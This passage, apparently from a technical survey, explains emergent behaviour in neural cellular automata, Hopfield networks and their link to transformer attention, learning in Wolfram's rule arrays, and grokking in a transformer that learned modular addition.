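Another measurement used transfer entropy, which indicates how much the present state x of one cell improves a prediction of a neighbour's next state y′, compared with a prediction from the neighbour's own present state y:

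T = Σ p(y′, y, x) · log( p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ).

In an undamaged lizard, cells in a few highly active spots predicted their outer neighbours better than those neighbours predicted them. During the first 20 steps after damage, prediction was stronger inward near the wound and outward further away. Masumori and colleagues do not treat the measure as evidence of direct causes, because neighbouring cells perceive overlapping areas, and one may predict another only because both respond to a third. The results therefore don't establish that corrections flow in while information about the damage flows out.

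They also asked how a cell's own state and its two Sobel values together predict its next change. At rest, most of the information was available only from all three together, but during repair, more of it was available from each one alone. This duplication might protect the repair from errors, but the researchers did not test this.

### When repair fails

Spitznagel and Keuper measured repair in automata that each learned five emojis. They trained the automata with a sample pool and damage, and compared several ways for cells to perceive their neighbours. Recovery is the share of the damage that the automaton undoes, so 100% means the picture is as good as it was before the damage. The error measures visible difference from the target and is 0 for identical pictures.

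| Perception | Weights | Error before damage | Error after repair | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed Sobel filters | 8,000 | 0.124 | 0.144 | 84.92% |
| trained filters, 3 × 3 cells | 23,000 | 0.060 | 0.128 | 58.74% |
| trained filters with adjustable positions | 27,000 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 96.17% |
| trained filters, 5 × 5 cells | 51,000 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 89.58% |
| 3 × 3 filters and wider, spaced-out filters | 71,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 98.32% |

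Each percentage compares an automaton with its own earlier picture, so the percentages can mislead. The trained 3 × 3 filters had the lowest recovery, but their repaired picture was closer to the target than that of the Sobel filters, whose original picture was worse. Cells that could perceive a wider area generally repaired better. The number of weights alone does not explain this, since the filters with adjustable positions had about half as many weights as the 5 × 5 filters and did better. Without the sample pool, the automata failed to recover and drifted or collapsed.

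An automaton can also repair itself into the wrong pattern. Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026), in *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, studied a gecko pattern that changes between green and blue when it receives a signal. When they erased the middle of a blue gecko, it healed into a complete green one. When the signal kept arriving every 150 steps, the automaton spiralled between the two colours without fully reaching either.

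To understand this, they compressed each configuration to a point on a plane and mapped the direction in which the rule moves it. Whatever colour the gecko was before, it becomes green if damage pushes it towards one side of the plane and blue if damage pushes it towards the other. A complete, stable gecko therefore does not prove that the automaton has restored the original. This example comes from a single trained automaton, so it does not show how common such errors are.

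When the map showed the whole grid as one point, the gecko's behaviour formed a single loop between green and blue. When it showed each cell as a separate point, Stovold and colleagues found many more clusters, and which one a cell joined depended on its neighbours. They attribute the difference to the loss, which is calculated from the whole picture and so rewards simple behaviour at that level. The loop developed through training. After 2,000 rounds the gecko could turn blue but not green again, and by 4,000 rounds it could do both.

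### Did training put the shape in?

One can fairly object that nothing new arises when an automaton draws a lizard, because the lizard was the target. The rule even has more weights (roughly 8,300) than the target has values (40 × 40 × 4 = 6,400). In Turing's example, by contrast, four coefficients and a ratio of speeds determine the spacing of a pattern of any size. The trained rule is local but not simple compared with what it produces. The lizard is therefore a case of what some researchers call "knowledge-in" emergence, in which complicated inputs supply the complexity, as opposed to "knowledge-out" emergence from simple parts.

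The objection holds for the finished shape but not for everything the automaton does. The loss did not specify the hidden channels, the order in which the parts grow or, in automata trained without damage, the repair. These arose because the automaton had to produce and keep a picture through local steps. Behaviours that the loss leaves open are not always useful, though, since they also include the explosions, the decay and the green gecko.

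Conventional image networks that draw the whole picture in one pass can also repair damage, and they recovered 100% of it in Spitznagel and Keuper's tests. Repair in an automaton needs explaining because the cells manage it without any of them perceiving the whole picture.

Training on a texture constrains the automaton less, because the loss does not specify where each feature belongs. Niklasson and colleagues ran the automaton's output and a sample image through a pretrained image-recognition network. For each pair of visual features, the loss compares how strongly the two occur together in each image, regardless of their positions. An automaton trained on a picture of bubbles produced bubbles that drifted at different speeds without touching. If two came too close, one collapsed. Damaged bubbles grew back. The loss had no term for movement, avoidance or repair, but the sample image and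 the recognition network supplied a great deal of information about how bubbles look, and training again used a sample pool.

The objection can be tested more strictly where the true rule is known. Richardson, Antal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained automata on the Gray–Scott equations, a chemical model in Turing's tradition:

∂A/∂t = D_A∇²A − AB² + α(1 − A)
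∂B/∂t = D_B∇²B + AB² − (γ + α)B.

Two units of B convert one unit of A into another B. A supply replenishes A, while B gradually disappears. When A diffuses twice as fast as B and the parameters α and γ have suitable values, the chemicals form a maze pattern. The automaton had eight channels, six of them hidden, and fewer than 800 weights. It learned from 1,024 steps of the chemical simulation on a 64 by 64 grid.

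Richardson and colleagues then ran the trained automaton for 2,048 steps from a starting configuration unlike any in training. The best versions still closely followed the true equations. Memorizing one maze would not have helped from a different start, so they had learned something about how the pattern develops. Training worked best when the loss compared the automaton with the simulation only at every 32nd step. Automata trained on more closely spaced steps were more often unstable from the new start.

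An automaton can learn to form a realistic pattern without learning the right rule. When random noise made up less than 20% of the training data, the automaton still learned the correct maze. Between 20% and 50%, it learned a different Turing-like pattern, and above 50% it produced a flat surface. Richardson and colleagues note that several rules can lead to similar patterns. A realistic pattern is therefore weak evidence that a trained automaton has found the mechanism behind the original.

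### Dividing the work between start and rule

An automaton that grows from one cell must hold nearly all the information about its shape in its weights. Many animal embryos start with more information, because the mother deposits molecules unevenly in the egg, which marks out the body's axes. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026) gave automata a similar advantage. They added a second small network that turns each cell's coordinates into its starting colour and opacity, and trained both networks together on 20 emojis. The automaton's own filters don't distinguish between directions, so the starting pattern has to indicate which way is up.

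Montero and colleagues compared an automaton that grows emojis from starting patterns with one that has no starting pattern and whose cells instead receive a code for the desired emoji. During training, each cell updated with a probability of 0.75 at each step. When the researchers lowered this probability to as little as 0.25 after training, the automaton with starting patterns hardly got worse, while the other soon failed. This advantage depended on cells missing some updates during training, because automata of both kinds trained without missed updates got much worse when some were missed later.

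With starting patterns, the automaton also reproduced up to 16 emojis with less loss of quality, even though this version had about 1,400 weights and the other had 1,500. The starting patterns drawn by the second network shared some symmetries with the target emojis. When that network was made more powerful, the final pictures improved, but the starting patterns did not resemble the targets more closely. Montero and colleagues conclude that a good starting pattern makes the target easier for the cells to reach, but is not necessarily closer to it.

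When the pattern had to grow from an egg-shaped region, the learned starting patterns were wavy bands, much like the bands of gene activity in early fruit fly embryos. Montero and colleagues take this as a sign that such bands are close to optimal. That is a bold conclusion to draw from one kind of network, which builds its output from sine waves and so may favour bands anyway.

Pajouheshgar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata*, grew pictures on a grid of 96 by 96 cells and then used a small decoder to fill in the space between cells, producing an image of 768 by 768 pixels. This avoids most of the memory problem, and the pictures still grow back after severe damage. In a similar system for textures, swapping decoders between trained automata changed the fine detail but not the coarse layout, so only the layout comes from interaction between cells. The decoder uses only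 the cells immediately around each point, which can leave faint patches in the image.

The weights themselves may contain simple controls over form. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, looked for changes to a rule that would make an emoji wider or taller. Their automaton has 12,416 weights. They restricted the change in each layer to a table whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ, so that two short lists of numbers determine the whole table. One such change has only 320 adjustable numbers, or 2.6% of the total. The rule for a stretched emoji is then

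W = W₀ + c · log(dₓ) · Δₓ + c · log(dᵧ) · Δᵧ,

where W₀ contains the original weights, Δₓ and Δᵧ are the changes for width and height, dₓ and dᵧ are the desired scaling factors, and c is a constant. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and doubling is the exact opposite of halving.

Hartl and colleagues trained the two changes on a blue fish in 25 combinations of width and height, from 25 to 49 pixels. The changes also worked for sizes in between and for somewhat smaller and larger ones. Without further training, the same changes resized a green lizard and a red fire extinguisher and largely preserved the details inside each. However, the rules for all three images were variations on one set of weights that the researchers had trained on 120 emojis together. Automata trained separately may use their hidden channels in entirely different ways, so Hartl and colleagues do not expect the same changes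 to work across them.

They also looked for a change of this kind that would enable repair in automata incapable of it, but in their first attempts they did not find one that worked across different shapes.

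## Memory as a state that a network settles into

A damaged lizard automaton returns to its shape, but it is hard to say why it settles there, because gradient descent found its weights. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network whose weights come from a short formula and which provably settles. Hopfield wanted a memory that people could search by content, so that a fragment of a reference, even a misspelt one, would retrieve the whole reference.

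Most of the ingredients of Hopfield's model already existed. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, points out that Amari, Anderson and Kohonen had developed associative memories by the early 1970s. Hopfield's contribution was to treat recall as a physical system moving towards lower energy. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton.

### The storage rule

The network has N units, each in state 1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but the formulas are simpler with 1 and −1.) The weight wᵢⱼ between units i and j is the same in both directions, and no unit has a connection to itself. At each step, one randomly chosen unit adds up its input,

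hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ,

and takes state 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the total is zero, the unit keeps its state. Unlike a cell in an automaton, a unit can receive input from every other unit.

To store p configurations ξ¹, …, ξᵖ, Hopfield set the weights to

wᵢⱼ = ξᵢ¹ξⱼ¹ + ξᵢ²ξⱼ² + … + ξᵢᵖξⱼᵖ.

Each memory adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same state in that memory, and subtracts 1 if their states differ. This is called a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps make the other fire.

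### Why the network must settle

The energy of a configuration is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum counts each pair of units once. Suppose unit i changes from sᵢ to sᵢ′. Only the terms that contain sᵢ change, and together they equal −sᵢhᵢ, so the energy changes by

ΔE = −(sᵢ′ − sᵢ)hᵢ.

If the unit flips, its new state has the same sign as hᵢ, and sᵢ′ − sᵢ is twice the new state, so the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. If it doesn't flip, the energy stays the same. Because the energy never rises, the network can't return to a configuration after a flip has taken it out of that configuration. There are only 2ᴺ configurations, so the flips must eventually stop.

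For example, storing the single memory (1, 1, −1, −1) gives these weights:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The network starts from (1, −1, −1, −1), in which the second unit is wrong. Three of the six pairs contribute 1 to the energy and three contribute −1, so E = 0. The second unit's input is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) + (−1) × (−1) = 3, so it flips to 1. All six pairs now contribute −1, and the energy has fallen to −6. The order of updates makes no difference here, because the other three units already have the same signs as their inputs.

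If two of the four units are wrong, the outcome depends on which unit updates first. Every unit then has an input opposite to its state, so the first one to update flips. If that unit was wrong, the network goes on to restore the memory. Otherwise the network settles into the memory's opposite, (−1, −1, 1, 1).

The proof depends on updating one unit at a time. Suppose two units with a weight of −1 between them are both in state 1. If they update together, both switch to −1, then back to 1, and so on forever. If they update one at a time, the first switches to −1 and the second stays at 1.

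The proof also requires the weights between each pair of units to be equal in both directions, but networks without this symmetry often settle too. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random, unequal weights. Most runs ended in a stable configuration, while a few ended in a short cycle or wandered among similar configurations.

### How many memories fit

All memories share the same weights, so each one interferes with the recall of the others. When the network is exactly in the first memory, the input to unit i is

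hᵢ = (N − 1)ξᵢ¹ + interference.

The first term pushes the unit towards its correct state. For random memories, the interference is a sum of (p − 1)(N − 1) random numbers, each 1 or −1, so its typical size is the square root of (p − 1)(N − 1). With 1,000 units (N) and 100 memories (p), the first term has size 999 and the interference is typically about 314, so fewer than one unit in a thousand would flip.

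In a large network, recall collapses suddenly as more memories are stored, whereas this estimate predicts a gradual increase in errors. The collapse happens because each unit that flips can add to the interference at the others. *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) accounts for this feedback with methods from the physics of disordered magnets, and shows that recall works up to about 0.138 memories per unit. At that limit, the network still settles close to the memory, with only 1.5% of the units wrong. Beyond it, the network still has many stable configurations, but they no longer serve to recall any of the memories, old or new.

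The capacity depends on what counts as successful recall:

| Requirement | Limit for N units | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| the network settles close to the memory | 0.138N | 138 |
| every unit is correct | N / (2 ln N) | 72 |
| memories have lower energy than any disordered configuration | 0.051N | 51 |

These limits apply to very large networks and random, unrelated memories. In smaller networks the collapse is less abrupt. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network recalled five memories almost perfectly. With 15 memories, about half stayed nearly intact and the rest changed into very different states. Similar memories interfere with each other more. When two of eight memories differed in 30 of the 100 units, both usually remained stable, but when they differed in only 10, they often merged.

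The limit of 0.138 is also specific to the Hebbian rule, and other rules can store up to N memories. Hopfield found that restricting every weight to the range from −3 to 3 prevents overload. New memories then gradually overwrite old ones, so the network remembers only the most recent ones.

### False memories

The opposite of every memory is as stable as the memory itself, since reversing all the units leaves every product sᵢsⱼ unchanged. Other false memories are mixtures. Take three random memories and give each unit the state it has in at least two of them. This mixture agrees with each memory in about three quarters of the units, so the input to unit i is approximately

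hᵢ = (N/2)(ξᵢ¹ + ξᵢ² + ξᵢ³).

The input has the same sign as the majority, so no unit flips. There are also stable configurations that don't resemble any particular memory.

Hopfield stored five memories in networks of 30 units and started the networks from random configurations. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored memory or its opposite, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable configurations with no obvious meaning.

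A little randomness can remove the mixtures. Suppose a unit takes state 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2hᵢ/(NT))),

where T, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. For large networks with few memories, Amit and colleagues report that mixtures are stable only below T = 0.46, while the memories themselves last until T = 1. Temperatures between these values keep the memories and eliminate the mixtures.

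### Which abilities did Hopfield design?

Hopfield chose the storage rule to make particular configurations stable, so the memories exist by design. His claim that the network's computational abilities "spontaneously arose" is therefore only partly true.

Hopfield wanted the network to correct errors and complete partial memories, and it does both with a rule that uses only complete memories. If 20% of the units are wrong, the correct units outnumber the wrong ones by 60% of N, so the term that favours the memory is still about 0.6N. In the network with 1,000 units and 100 memories, this term is about 600 and the interference is about 314, so about 97% of the units receive an input of the correct sign. Completion works the same way. If 40% of a memory is missing and the gaps are filled with random guesses, about half the guesses are wrong, so again 20% of all units are wrong.

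The same rule also produces unwanted false memories. It favors states that agree with stored memories, and a state can agree with several at once. Since the rule produces both useful and unwanted properties, usefulness is a poor test of whether a property was designed.

The network's memory also does not depend on exact weights. When Hopfield kept only the sign of each weight, the network could still store about 64% as many memories at the same error rate. This robustness is one reason researchers now apply the model to systems other than neurons. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews its use in modeling the development of cell types and the self-assembly of molecules.

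Only some of the network's behavior counts as emergent under Bedau's definition. The energy proof shows without simulation that the network will settle, and the equations of Amit and colleagues predict the typical share of errors. But finding out which configuration a particular cue leads to usually requires running the network.

### Dense associative memory

Let Mₖ be the sum of ξᵢᵏsᵢ over all units, which measures how well the current configuration matches memory k. Apart from a constant, Hopfield's energy is then

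E = −½(M₁² + M₂² + … + Mₚ²).

In a network of 100 units, the correct memory has a match of 100, while an unrelated one typically has a match of about 10 or −10. Squaring these gives 10,000 and 100, so a large number of unrelated memories can together outweigh the correct one.

In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power n. With n = 4, the same two matches contribute 100,000,000 and 10,000. The capacity of such a dense associative memory grows as Nⁿ⁻¹ instead of N, if a small share of errors is acceptable. A year later, Mete Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential function and reached a capacity of about 2^(N/2). At that limit a memory is still stable, but it no longer attracts the configurations around it, so it is of little use for correcting errors.

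As Dehghani explains, storing each memory explicitly takes more parameters as the number of memories grows. These networks therefore don't fit more information into the same weights.

### The match with transformer attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to states made of continuous numbers. If the memories are the lists of numbers x₁, …, x_K and the current state is q, the update is

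new q = p₁x₁ + … + p_Kx_K, with pₖ = exp(β xₖ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·q).

The dot product xₖ·q multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The new state is an average of the memories in which better matches count for more, and β determines how much more. For instance, let the memories be (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the state (1, 0.5), so that the dot products are 2 and 1. With β = 1 the memories get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the new state is (1.46, 0.54), a blend. With β = 4 it is (1.96, 0.04), almost exactly the first memory. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating the update always brings the energy

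E = ½q·q − (1/β) log Σₖ exp(β xₖ·q)

towards a stationary value.

The update has the same form as attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models. A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. An attention layer uses trained weights to turn each list into a query, a key and a value. For each token, it compares the query with the keys of the tokens that token can draw on, and outputs an average of their values. The average follows the formula above, with the keys as memories, the query as the state and β = 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The memories are tokens of the text the model is processing, so they change with every text, whereas Hopfield's memories are built into the weights.

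The match holds only under certain conditions:

- The values must be the same as the keys. Ramsauer and colleagues also allow values calculated from the keys, as a further step after the update. Ordinary transformers calculate values separately, and the result is then not necessarily a step towards lower energy.
- The match covers a single update. A transformer passes the result on to another layer with different weights, and does not repeat the update until the state settles.
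- One update retrieves a single memory only if that memory is sufficiently different from the others. Otherwise the result is a blend.
- The match covers attention alone, and a transformer has other components.

Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* that for a complete attention layer's output to be an exact step of gradient descent on an energy, the key weights must equal the value weights, and the query weights must equal those that produce the output. Language models with such layers could match ordinary ones with hundreds of millions of weights. The result doesn't show that ordinary transformers, which lack this constraint, also minimise an energy.

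Making the layer after attention a Hopfield network too requires a different architecture. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes one, the Energy Transformer, in which that layer has to use the same weights in both directions and apply them repeatedly.

### What the match explains

Attention takes only one step, which is puzzling because a Hopfield network keeps updating until it settles. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained a single attention layer to remove noise. In one task, each prompt contained 500 clean points from a sphere and one noisy point. The sphere's orientation changed from prompt to prompt, so the layer had to use the clean points to estimate the noisy point's original position.

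The best estimate is an average of the possible clean points x, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy point q. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the weight of x is proportional to

exp(−|x − q|² / 2σ²).

All points on the sphere are equally far from its centre, so expanding the square leaves exp(x·q/σ²) times a factor that is the same for every x. This is the attention formula with β = 1/σ². More noise means a smaller β and a broader average.

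The trained layer came close to the lowest possible error, and its calculation amounted to one step of gradient descent on a dense-memory energy. Further steps could make the estimate worse, because the state then moved to a minimum that no longer depended on the noisy point. The right answer for this task is a blend of memories, which would count as a false memory in Hopfield's network, rather than any single memory the state could settle into.

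Blending is also common in language models. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens were needed to make up 90% of the attention weight in BERT, a transformer from 2018. In the lower layers, many attention units spread this weight over more than half the tokens.

Researchers have also used the match between Hopfield networks and attention to modify transformers. In a fuller version of the Hopfield model, the match scores change gradually, and ordinary attention is the limiting case in which they adjust instantly. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) restored the gradual change by mixing each layer's scores with those of earlier layers. In a small GPT-2 model, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 22.87 to 20.70 without adding any weights. In a more modern architecture trained on the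 same text, perplexity fell only from 14.49 to 14.29, and the smallest image model did worse on one of its two tests.

The energy proof can't explain these gains, because Masumura and Taki used separate weights for keys and values, which removes the guarantee that the energy falls. They attribute the gains to sharing scores between layers, which kept the representations of different tokens more distinct. These representations tend to become nearly identical in deep transformers.

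Researchers still disagree about how much the match explains. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) accepts the formal equivalence but says that the link to associative memory "remains under-specified". *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) calls the resemblance to memory in the brain a functional analogy and finds no biological basis for how such networks learn. A Hopfield network's weights are computed directly from the memories with the Hebbian rule, while a transformer learns the weights that produce its queries, keys and values by backpropagation.

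## Learning as repeated small changes to the rule

Most tasks have no formula like the Hebbian rule, so people start from a useless rule and change it a little at a time, keeping the changes that help. It is not obvious why this works as often as it does, since most small changes to a complicated rule make it worse. A series of improvements can also end at a bad rule that no single small change improves.

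In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024; book edition October 2025), Wolfram looked for the simplest systems that can learn in this way.

### Learning by random mutation

One of Wolfram's models is an ordinary one-dimensional automaton with three colours, whose rule table has 3³ = 27 entries. A program searched for a table that makes the pattern from a single coloured cell die after exactly 40 steps. It started with a table that turns every cell white, then repeatedly changed one entry at random, ran the automaton, and discarded the change if it moved the pattern's lifetime further from 40 steps. The program found such a table among about 7.6 trillion possible ones. Other series of random changes led to quite different rules that produce the same lifetime.

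Another model, the rule array, lets the rule differ from cell to cell and from step to step. Each position in a grid of space and time uses either Rule 4 or Rule 146, and a mutation switches one position to the other rule. These choices act like the weights in a layered network, because the data pass through each position only once.

Under Rule 4, a cell is black only if it was black before and both its neighbours were white, so a single black cell lasts forever. Rule 146 turns an isolated black cell white and the cells on either side black. An easy way to make a pattern last exactly 50 steps is therefore to use Rule 4 everywhere except at one position, where Rule 146 removes the black cell at the right moment. The positions on either side use Rule 4, so they stay white and the pattern ends. Random mutation also reaches a lifetime of 50, but usually with a disorderly mixture of the two rules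 that produces a complicated pattern.

Rule arrays can also learn a mathematical function, such as Wolfram's example, which jumps between 0 and 1 as x increases. The position of a single black cell in the first row encodes x, and the position of a black cell in the last row encodes the answer. After 50,000 mutations, an array came close to computing the function, and nearly all other runs succeeded too.

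The program kept every mutation that did not increase the loss, which here is the total difference between the array's answers and the correct ones. It therefore also kept neutral mutations, which left the loss unchanged but turn out to be important. In a run that aimed for a lifetime of 30, the program tried 1,705 mutations and kept 780. The lifetime can't have improved nearly 780 times on its way to 30, so most of the kept mutations must have been neutral.

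Wolfram also tried a more systematic method, which tests every possible mutation at each step and applies the best one. In the function-fitting problem, it got stuck from almost any starting point. It tests each mutation separately, so it can't find two changes that help only in combination. A method that accepts neutral mutations can make the first of those changes by chance. The systematic method is also slow. In an n by n array, it has to test n² mutations and update n² cells for each, which takes about n⁴ operations per step. Backpropagation avoids these repeated tests in networks with continuous weights because it computes all the derivatives in one backward pass.

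Not every system of this kind can learn. In 1985 Wolfram experimented with arrays in which each position kept the same rule at every step, and they showed no learning. In the density-classification experiments, most searches stopped at the block-expanding shortcut, which suggests that small changes may not easily lead to good rules.

### Inputs outside the training set

The training inputs in the function-fitting problem were rows with one black cell. Wolfram then ran the trained array from every possible first row. The most common result was an all-white row, which encodes no answer. The next most common were exactly the rows for 0 and 1, followed by a row that contained both answers. Wolfram compares the rows for 0 and 1 to attractors. Small changes to the input sometimes switched the result from one row to another, and there was no simple description of which inputs led to which result.

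This is weaker than generalisation in the usual sense, because a row with several black cells doesn't encode a value of x and so has no correct answer. The experiment shows that the array tends to produce familiar outputs, but not whether it has learned the function.

Wolfram built a miniature transformer from logical operations and also trained it by mutation, which provides a better test. After training on part of a sine wave, the transformer continued the wave far beyond the training data. When the data came from a more complicated formula, it continued the curve incorrectly, and each training run gave a different result.

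### Computations that happen to work

Wolfram concludes that training picks out, from the enormous variety of behaviour that simple programs produce, a computation that "just happens to achieve the right results", rather than building a structured mechanism. He compares the result to a wall made of stones that were lying around, whose pattern has no deeper explanation than the shapes of the stones. He expects most of these computations to be irreducible, meaning that no explanation of what they do would be essentially shorter than running them. On this view, a general account of how trained systems work is impossible, although limited regularities may exist.

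Wolfram built arrays by hand to compute the elementary rules 30 and 110, using the rules' formulas, and anyone can follow how these arrays work. Mutation produced smaller arrays that compute the same rules, but nobody can see how they work by looking at them.

That is also the weak point of the argument, because a computation can look random and still have a simple description. Rule 22, for example, has an exact formula when it starts from one black cell. The evolved rules for density classification each had 128 table entries that looked arbitrary, yet researchers could explain how the rules worked in terms of particles and predict their accuracy. Wolfram does not prove that any of the trained arrays is irreducible.

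The tasks and the acceptance criterion may also have favoured obscure solutions. A lifetime of exactly 50 steps has little structure that a rule could use. The criterion also did not favour simple arrays over equally accurate complicated ones, which are probably far more numerous. A task with a clear mathematical structure, and a training method that discourages large weights, could produce a solution that is easier to understand.

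### A network that learned modular addition

Modular addition is such a task. Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on such problems first memorise their examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

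Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer with four attention units and 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible problems and soon answered all the training problems correctly, while still failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples (epochs), its accuracy on the other problems rose to nearly 100%.

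Each epoch was a single step of a refined form of gradient descent. The step used all the examples at once, so the only randomness was in the choice of examples and the starting weights. Each step also applied weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1.

The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. If 113 equal steps make a full turn, taking 100 steps and then 50 more ends at the same point as taking 37. In detail, with w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k:

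1. The input weights turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the coordinates of two points on a circle.
2. The attention units and neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),
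 which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A single value of k barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five waves count equally, the correct answer has a total of 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

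Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. Only these five of the 56 possible frequencies mattered in the later layers, and for 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for most of the neuron's activity. The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the more than 1.4 million output values.

They also tested the explanation by removing parts of the computation, a method called ablation. The neurons' activity affects the output almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The loss in the table below is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer.

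| Version of the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.00000024 |
| only the ten directions kept | 0.00000012 |
| only the five frequencies kept in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
| the ten directions removed | 5.27 |
| equal probability for every answer | 4.73 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing. Removing everything that the explanation leaves out made the network slightly better.

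The network learned its trigonometric method without anyone programming it in. Repeated small changes that reduce a loss, the same kind of procedure that Wolfram describes, produced a method that fits into a few lines of mathematics. The pattern in the weights is easy to miss without a Fourier transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves. A network can therefore look as if it just happens to work until somebody finds the right way to describe it.

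### What changed before the jump

The circuit formed gradually, even though test accuracy rose suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked its growth with two measurements. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are left in its outputs, so it falls as the circular method develops. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. Removing them barely affects a network that has memorised the answers, so a rise in the excluded loss means that the network has begun to use the circular method even for examples it was trained on.

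| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | falls | high | high | falls | |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | low | high | begins to fall | rises | falls |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | falls sharply |

The circuit was thus mostly complete before test accuracy jumped. During the cleanup phase, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit on new problems.

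Nanda and colleagues could not have used these measurements as a forecast, because calculating them required knowing the finished network's frequencies. They also had no way to predict when the jump would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms of neural networks, notes that most such measures are derived from a finished mechanism, and regards grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely.

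### Why generalisation comes late

Weight decay could explain the delay. Once a network fits its training examples, the loss is nearly the same whether it memorises the answers or calculates them. But the circular method needs smaller weights, so weight decay slowly shifts the network towards it. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this idea to predict two further effects, which they then observed. A network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on too few examples, and one trained on an intermediate number may learn to generalise only partially.

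Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for the length of the delay. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, decay alone multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. The sum of squared weights, V, therefore shrinks exponentially, and the delay is proportional to

(1/ηλ) · log(V when memorised / V after generalising).

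With ηλ = 0.001, for example, unopposed decay takes about 1,150 steps to reduce V to a tenth, and halving the weight decay doubles that time.

In 293 training runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both weight decay (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit) and learning rate (R² = 0.92). Truong and colleagues could predict the remaining delay from measurements at the moment of memorisation, with an average error of about 35%. On one task the weights grew after memorisation instead of shrinking, and none of the 15 runs had a delay, as the theory requires.

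The derivation treats the network as approximately linear near the memorised solution. According to the calculation given with it, this would require a width far above 2,000. The networks tested had a width of 128, so the case for the approximation depends on the close fit. The formula also omits a constant factor that can be large. In Nanda and colleagues' network, ηλ was also 0.001, but about 8,000 steps passed between memorisation and the jump. Decay alone would have shrunk V about nine-million-fold in that time, so the need to keep the training answers correct must have prevented most of the shrinkage.

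Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking, or delayed generalisation, can occur even without a neural network, in ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs while penalising large weights. This model has no layers in which a circuit could form. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore no sign that a system has discovered a new method, and only examining its internal workings can show that it has.

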